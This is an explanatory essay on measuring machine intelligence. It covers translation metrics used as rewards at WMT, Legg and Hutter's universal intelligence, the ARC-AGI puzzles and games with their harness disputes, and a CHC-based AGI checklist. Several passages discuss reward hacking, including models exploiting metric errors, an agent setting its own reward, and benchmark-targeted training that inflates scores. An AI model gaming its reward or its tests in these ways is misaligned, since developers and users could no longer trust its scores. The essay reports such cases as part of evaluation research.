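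One of the evaluators was the same version of MetricX that had supplied the reward. It used a reference translation during the evaluation and gave the lowest possible score to text in the wrong language, which should have prevented the crudest reward hacking. But a model trained on MetricX could still have learned its subtler errors, so a higher MetricX score is weak evidence of better translation. XCOMET isn't fully independent either, given what Pombal and colleagues found about related metrics.

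spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, and Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, were the more independent checks, and neither was part of the reward. Liu and colleagues also had people evaluate translations and present the results as further support for the improvement. The human evaluation matters most because spBLEU has the usual weaknesses of metrics based on word overlap, and a language model may share some of the trained metrics' errors.

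### Language models as targets

Metrics such as XCOMET and CometKiwi have become less attractive as targets. *Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT26 results in which CometKiwi had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.724 and XCOMET-XXL 0.822, while chrF reached 0.890 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 0.924. Some developers have turned to language models instead. For *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), a University of Amsterdam team had a model translate a passage, then asked it for a better translation. The team used language models to compare candidates in pairs and told them to ignore the candidates' order and length. These instructions address two known biases of language-model judges, but not any that are still unknown.

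Tencent, the company behind Shy-hunyuan-MT, now uses its own judge, TransRubric, as the main score for its translation models. It wanted one score to both measure progress and guide development, the combination that causes interference. TransRubric averages the scores of two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5. In Tencent's general translation tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its reasoning mode came first on TransRubric, with 94.09. It came fourth on GEMBA, which used a different judge, scoring 82.68 against 83.25 for Claude Opus 5.5. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models favour output from their own family, and that may have happened here. But the difference on GEMBA is small, and one can't tell which ranking is right without human ratings.

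### The rule change at WMT26

In 2025 the organisers used AutoRank to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating. They took the eight top-ranked constrained systems, then filled the remaining places with the top-ranked of the rest. Systems that missed the cut kept their AutoRank as the official result. A system with an inflated score could therefore displace a better one, which would then get no human rating to reveal the mistake. For Egyptian Arabic, Command A made the cut with a preliminary AutoRank of 8.3, and human raters placed it among the best systems. AyaExpanse-32B just missed the cut at 8.4, so nobody knows whether it was as good.

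The plan to have people rate all the systems at WMT26 largely removed this risk. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) promised "no downsampling using automatic metrics", and the organisers also decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. They did not explain these changes, but the 2025 results are an obvious reason for them.

Teams can still train on metrics or use them to rerank translations, but a high automatic score no longer secures a place in the human evaluation. Besides broken systems, the organisers could leave out the worst unconstrained ones if there were far too many entries. They did not explain how they would identify the worst before people had rated them.

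## Universal intelligence: a general definition that cannot be computed

Researchers who want to measure general intelligence don't agree on what the term means. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that intelligence is the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this phrase into a formula that covers every task a computer could set. It is hard to think of a broader measure, but nobody can calculate the formula's value.

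### Agents, environments and rewards

The formula uses the framework of reinforcement learning. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys, and the *environment* is whatever it interacts with. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent must learn from experience which actions bring rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, but an agent that keeps count of the results can notice that coins are biased and change its guess.

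V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Suppose an environment has two buttons and offers a reward of 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The agent receives a cycle's reward only if it presses the correct button, which is left in odd-numbered cycles and right in even-numbered ones. An agent that always follows this pattern has a V of 1, and one that presses at random has a V of 1/2.

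### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the rule 2k is simple. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58.

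Their measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because no program can do much better than list the results. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, since a bit has two possible values. The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is then

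Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

If the two-button environment had a complexity of 10, an agent that followed the pattern would gain 1/1,024 from it. With a complexity of 20, it would gain less than a millionth.

An environment can be complex but easy if it behaves in a very intricate way and still gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor is about explanations of the environment, and they wanted agents that apply it well to score higher on average.

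### From Deep Blue to AIXI

Some agents can be ranked without calculating Υ. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

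AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the highest possible score but, like Υ, cannot be computed. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would fall on this scale. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) argues that humans are nowhere near the maximum, though intuitively they should score above worms and rocks. Researchers still use the scale loosely like this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI and superintelligence on it, with AIXI at the upper end, and argues that a continuous scale makes exact thresholds unnecessary.

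### Why nobody can compute it

To find the K of a string, one would have to prove that a program is the shortest one that produces it. However long one waits, some of the shorter programs will still be running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs for the string without ever proving that the latest is the shortest. The formula also sums over infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever.

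Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compared it with randomness, which mathematicians can define as the absence of any pattern that would allow compression. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so people run a limited set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a sequence that had an obvious pattern but still counted as random. This is a good argument for keeping the construct separate from the proxy, but Legg and Hutter leave others to find the proxy.

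### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on a *reference machine*, which is in effect a choice of programming language. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. One agent earns a reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, and another does the opposite.

| Reference machine | K of A | K of B | Score of the agent that succeeds in A | Score of the agent that succeeds in B |
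|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 10 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

The agents behave the same way under both machines, but each is about 32 times as intelligent as the other under one of them.

The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs if it is first given a translator, a program of some fixed length c, so switching machines adds at most c bits to the complexity of any object. In the example, the translators must be at least 5 bits long, but 5 bits would hardly matter for an object with a complexity of a million bits.

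A fixed difference in complexity between reference machines, though, changes an environment's weight by the same factor whether its complexity is 5 or a million. A difference of five bits changes the weight by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and a 100-bit translator between machines allows a factor of up to about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the order of agents. They suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

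Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. They imagined an environment in which one first action, say left, brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing forever. One can build a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and shares the rest among all the others. Every agent that starts with left then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. If the AIXI based on an ordinary reference machine happens to start with right, it gets one of the lowest scores, while a program that only chooses left gets one of the highest.

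AIXI's initial beliefs also depend on a reference machine, and a bad choice of machine can make it perform badly. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" machine that gives AIXI a strong initial belief that departing from some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, will end all rewards forever. AIXI could discover that the belief is false only by departing from the policy, which it never does as long as it expects the policy to bring more than some small reward. Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum when an ordinary machine supplies the weights. A system that only predicts a sequence doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whether or not its prediction was right.

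Requiring a short translator between machines does not prevent this problem. If the cut-off for the small reward is 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to create, is "entirely subjective".

They also described their machines as unnatural, and the result doesn't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would greatly change how two capable agents compare. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude unnatural machines. Markus Müller (2010) tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to and from a standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

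Later research looked for desirable properties in a reference machine. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) identifies symmetries in K under which making an agent treat rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards reverses the sign of its intelligence score. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes this symmetry as a desirable property, which would narrow the choice of machine but not settle it.

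*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares agents without using the weights. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more there, and a mathematical device called an ultrafilter determines which sets of votes form a majority. Different ultrafilters can produce different winners, so this method also involves an arbitrary choice.

### Two approximate tests

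Hernández-Orallo had already used a computable variant of K in the C-test of the late 1990s, which asks people to continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on a conventional IQ test. However, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs in 2003 that scored about as well as humans on IQ tests. Simple programs could also score well on tests that only ask for the next item in a series.

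In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) therefore proposed a test in which the agent has to act. They called it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It adapts to the agent's level, and they intended it for animals and people as well as machines. Because a short test can include only a few environments, these have to react quickly and distinguish good agents from bad ones. Complex environments count for more than they do in Legg and Hutter's formula.

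In place of K, they used Leonid Levin's Kt, which also counts running time:

Kt = smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of the number of steps it takes)

A 20-bit program has a value of 30 if it runs for 1,024 steps and about 50 if it runs for a billion. Kt can be computed because the search can abandon any program that runs too long to have the smallest value.

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which Legg and Veness (2011) presented in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stays closer to the original formula. It generates environments by choosing the bits of a program at random. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), so short programs turn up more often and no further weighting is necessary. With N sampled programs, the estimate is just the average reward:

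AIQ = (1/N) × sum of the agent's rewards over the N programs

Legg and Veness chose BF, a language with only eight instructions, as the reference machine, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. In each cycle, a program reads the agent's actions and outputs an observation and a reward from −100 to +100. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, so they didn't need to know whether it would ever stop. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit.

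They also ran every program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an AIQ of zero. To compare two agents, they used the same sample of programs for both, so that neither got easier environments. Sampling some kinds of program more often than others made the estimates about four times as efficient. These methods let them estimate the AIQ of several artificial agents over episodes of different lengths.

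One of Legg and Veness's main aims was to find out how much the choice of reference machine matters in practice. Tests in BF alone can't show this, because the same agents might rank differently in another language. Legg and Veness expected a simple machine to favour small abstract and logical problems, similar to the number series and puzzles in IQ tests. An AIQ score is therefore evidence of how well an agent learns to solve such problems from scratch, and weaker evidence of how well it does anything else.

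### Is intelligence the same as earning rewards?

A chess master who loses on purpose earns as little reward as a beginner, so Υ can't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of interest. Legg and Hutter replied that using rewards restricts the measure very little, since an environment can give rewards for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else, just as trainers do when they teach animals. But they conceded that in animal tests it is hard to separate an animal's ability to solve a task from its ability to work out what the task is. The measure suits programs built to maximise reward better than people or animals, whose goals a tester can't set.

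They also admitted that rewards don't come from the universe itself, and that a more accurate model would include a separate system to judge the agent's performance. If the agent controlled its own reward, the perfect agent would give itself the maximum, an extreme case of reward hacking. They made the reward part of the environment to keep the definition simple.

The philosopher Ned Block raised another objection by imagining a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter said they didn't care how an agent works as long as it succeeds across a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter later proved that, if rewards count for less the later they come, a table of AIXI's first moves can score as close to the maximum as one likes. No real computer could hold a useful table of this kind, but the proof shows that an agent can have a high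 Υ without any ability to learn. That ability is central to François Chollet's rival definition of intelligence.

### Whether the weights fit the world

A measure of general intelligence has to favor some environments over others, because the "No Free Lunch" theorem says that all algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged evenly over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to Υ because its weights are uneven, but the result then depends on whether they chose the right weights.

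Useful tasks usually take a lot of information to describe, so they add little to Υ. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, playing it perfectly would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score, and mastering a million other tasks of the same complexity would not noticeably change the score either. Legg and Hutter answer that an agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, so it would be a powerful machine by any standard. This argument is less helpful for comparing two ordinary agents, one of which may be better at puzzles and the other at useful work.

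*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the idea of measuring decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule for choosing between explanations and doesn't imply that simple tasks are more important or more common.

Legg and Veness suggested that a more complex reference machine could resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and some basic physics, so that likely challenges would have more weight. Such a machine would be much harder to build, and its designers would have to decide which parts of the world to include. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on energy efficiency, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. The result is easy to compute, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, as with any other benchmark.

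## ARC-AGI: measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks

Legg and Hutter's formula rewards an agent for performing well, whether it learned to do so or had the answers from the start. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that performance alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge of a task into a program or by training the program on practically unlimited data. A chess program made this way may beat every human player without being able to learn draughts. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

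### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking three quantities into account.

- *Priors* (P) are what the system already knows about the solution before it starts on the task.
- *Experience* (E) is the new and relevant information it receives while learning. Repeating something the system has already learned adds nothing.
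- *Generalisation difficulty* (GD) is how far the solution has to go beyond the simplest rule that would have worked in training.

All three rely on Kolmogorov complexity, K. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and let K(S | b) be the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has b as input. Then

P = (K(S) − K(S | system at the start)) / K(S)

GD = K(S | system at the start, simplest training solution) / K(S)

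E adds up how much the data from each training step shortens K(S | system), and divides the total by K(S).

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also labelled "true". A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one would get −0.1 right, but it is longer than the simple rule, and the training data can be fitted without the extra length.

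Each task contributes

value of the task × skill reached × expected GD / (P + E)

and the average over all tasks is the system's intelligence. The value is a weight that the evaluator chooses. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.4, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.1 and the other 0.7, their ratios are 0.4/0.2 = 2 and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the faster learner counts as four times as intelligent on this task. A system with the whole solution built in would have a GD of zero and get no credit.

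Nobody can calculate this number either, since it depends on K. But Chollet's range of tasks is much narrower than Legg and Hutter's. He rejected their single absolute scale and argued that intelligence can be measured only relative to a set of tasks, and that for now these must be tasks that matter to humans. He did not claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A mathematician who learned slowly and then proved a hard theorem would score poorly on Chollet's ratio.

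### The puzzles

In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one task, for example, a diagonal line grows across the grid and bounces off a red obstacle. Given a new first grid, the test-taker must construct the second, with the right size and every cell correct. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The score is the share of tasks solved.

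The puzzles require no language or school knowledge. They rely only on the ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to be born with, which developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge.

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but combines several rules or steps in one task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need about 300 seconds per task, compared with about 30 in ARC-AGI-1. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) explains that the main leaderboard uses 120 unpublished tasks and allows two attempts at each. The foundation calls these tasks "semi-private" because testing a company's model requires sending them to that company's servers, which carries a small risk of a leak.

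### The games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier levels. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

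The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent on finding out how the game works. If a person needs h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the level score is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the human figure is 10 actions on every level, and an AI completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is

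(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 0.11

It completed three of the five levels and scored 11%. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 can therefore hide a fair amount of success.

To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time. It originally used the second-best performer, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch. A revision in April changed this to roughly the median of those who completed the level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a launch score of 0.25% in the original version and 0.50% in the revised one.

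The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. But OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games.

### Which parts of the definition the tests measure

| Term | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Measured, as the share of tasks solved | Measured, as levels completed |
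| Experience on the task | Held to a few examples | Measured, as the number of actions |
| Priors | Not measured; the tasks need only Core Knowledge | Not measured; the games need only Core Knowledge |
| Generalisation difficulty | Not measured; the test tasks are new | Not measured; the private games differ from the public ones |

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition because it counts experience, but it still leaves out the rest of the ratio. Chollet listed among his benchmark's weaknesses that it doesn't measure generalisation difficulty. He also wrote that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than Core Knowledge. Large language models have far more, since everything they learned in training counts as a prior when they start a new puzzle. Knowing history or French probably doesn't help with coloured grids, but training on a million similar grids would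 help a great deal, and the score would not account for it.

### How the scores rose

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%, and the breakthrough that year was to let systems keep training during the test. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, scored much higher. Its successors then took less time to reach high scores on later versions of the benchmark.

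| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports a score of 97.5% for that model on ARC-AGI-1. Like many other benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 can no longer separate the best models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the top of the scale on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles but near the bottom on ARC-AGI-3's games, so doing well on the puzzles did not mean being able to learn the games.

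### The harness dispute

A language model has no memory of its own between moves, so software around it, called a *harness*, has to send it the game so far. The ARC Prize Foundation at first refused to allow harnesses tailored to the games on its official leaderboard. Evidence from Duke University supported this policy. Researchers there had built a harness using only three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such a harness mostly measure the cleverness of the people who wrote it.

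OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official set-up was not neutral either. The set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

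OpenAI stood to gain from a better score, and its 38.3% can't be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%, which comes from the harder semi-private games. But the two settings contain no information about ARC-AGI, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

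When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness gives every company's model the same interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long records. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score on the semi-private games and the cost of the whole run to the nearest thousand dollars at four of the six reasoning settings.

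| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, score | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The article also corrects a widespread comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which had appeared in The Next Web's own launch coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness.

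Both numbers depend on the harness as well as the model, because the model couldn't play without some record of its earlier moves. The Standard harness tests learning together with the ability to write useful notes. People who took the test had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The Provider Adapter gives Astra something similar, so it is the better guide to how Astra learns in normal use. The Standard harness is more useful for ranking models from different companies, though an identical interface can still disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to work with a different one.

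The foundation also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. The foundation treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools because the human testers had no comparable tools.

### Better learning

The strongest evidence for real progress is how few actions leading models need. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is demanding because it excludes people who failed the level. The foundation found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games the AI could complete.

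Blind trial and error could not have produced this result. The foundation accepted a level only if random play would complete it less than once in 10,000 tries, and it stops an AI that uses five times as many actions as a person. Astra's notes also suggest it understood the games. It recorded the rules, positions and planned moves in a compact code it invented during play.

Memorising the public games would not have helped much either. ARC Prize reports that one competitor in its 2026 contest said results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score.

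### Training aimed at the format

Developers can prepare a model for the hidden tasks without seeing them. The model can generate puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, a hidden one is likely to resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers have in ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much of the score depended on it.

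Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how far specialised training can go. A model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, was trained only on ARC data and solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. These are the company's own figures, but they raise doubts about ARC-AGI-1 as a measure of general ability. Chollet had speculated that a program that solved ARC at a human level could also do a wide range of other tasks that people can do. Cognizant's model comes fairly close to that level on ARC-AGI-1 but can't do tasks outside ARC.

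There is less evidence for ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the game format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though it can't show what data Anthropic used. The pattern also isn't evidence about Astra. Measuring how much of Astra's result carries over would require testing it on private games in a format its developers had no reason to expect.

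In Chollet's terms, such training increases the system's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty. The same score would then indicate less efficient learning, but the benchmark cannot correct for this.

### Search bought with computing

A system can also do well by trying many possible answers, which takes computing power more than insight. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks by searching for short rules, at a cost of $0.000035 per task.

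Search also did well on an early version of the games. The 2025 preview ranked contestants by levels completed, with the number of actions only as a tiebreaker, and a program could take up to 96,000 steps in one game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The winning entry, which scored 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored as widely as it could. The final scoring rule rewards this approach much less, giving an AI that needs five times as many actions as a person only 4% for the level.

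Spending affected scores most when reasoning models first succeeded on ARC-AGI. An early version of o3 scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 per task and 88% at over $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post. ARC Prize reported that on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that a system from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly revised Gemini 3 Pro's answers, scored 54% at $30 per task.

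Prices then fell too fast for spending to be the main explanation for high scores. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro matched o3's 75% for $0.49 per task, about 1/400 of o3's cost. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes Sol's cost per task on the two older tests as negligible. Spending also seems unlikely to explain Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard harness, its best run was the cheapest of the six, perhaps because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it.

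People are still far cheaper than Astra, whose 99.9% run cost roughly $340 per game. The human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Most of that pays for their time. The foundation estimates that the energy their brains use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

The action count leaves out the reasoning a model does before it acts. If a model considers a thousand possible moves and then makes ten, only the ten count. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing, since it measures how much information a learner needs and not how long it thinks, though he mentions efficiency in computing and energy as possible additions. By his definition, a system can therefore learn efficiently even if it needs a lot of expensive computing. Anyone judging whether the system is practical also has to consider cost,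 so the foundation plots it beside the score.

### Human parity and AGI

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, says that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That claim applies only to the benchmark. The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated in September that it does not claim Astra is AGI. Its reason is that the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most other problems.

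Whether ARC is a valid test is also an open question. In 2019 Chollet said its validity had not been established, and proposed large studies of how well people's ARC scores predict their other abilities and whether AI systems that do well on ARC are also more useful elsewhere. The foundation argues that the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 marked the arrival of reasoning models that went on to transform programming. This is some evidence of predictive validity, but the benchmark's makers identified the connection afterwards, and it concerns a few generations of models that were improving at almost everything.

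The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designs each version of the test to find the remaining gap between AI and humans. A score of 99.9% means that these 55 games no longer reveal a gap under Provider Adapter conditions. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

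## A checklist of human cognitive abilities as a definition of AGI

ARC-AGI tests how well a machine works out unfamiliar puzzles and games. It doesn't test whether the machine can understand speech, remember a conversation from last week or write a clear essay. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of such abilities. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores systems from 0 to 100%. The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the list.

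The checklist uses a human standard because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. This standard is also meant to keep intelligence separate from commercial success. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

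People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation is stronger between some tests than between others. People with a large vocabulary usually also know many facts, for example, and those who are good at rotating shapes in their minds are usually good at other visual puzzles. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain these correlations.

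Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory combines over a century of such studies into a three-level model of cognitive abilities. General intelligence, called g, is at the top. The second level contains broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and visual processing, and each covers several narrow abilities on the third level. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in McGrew's account of the theory. Most major IQ tests now follow CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to published criticism of it.

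They selected ten broad abilities and left out physical ones such as touch and movement. Each is worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Passing school exams in science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
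| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a film | 2 | 4 |
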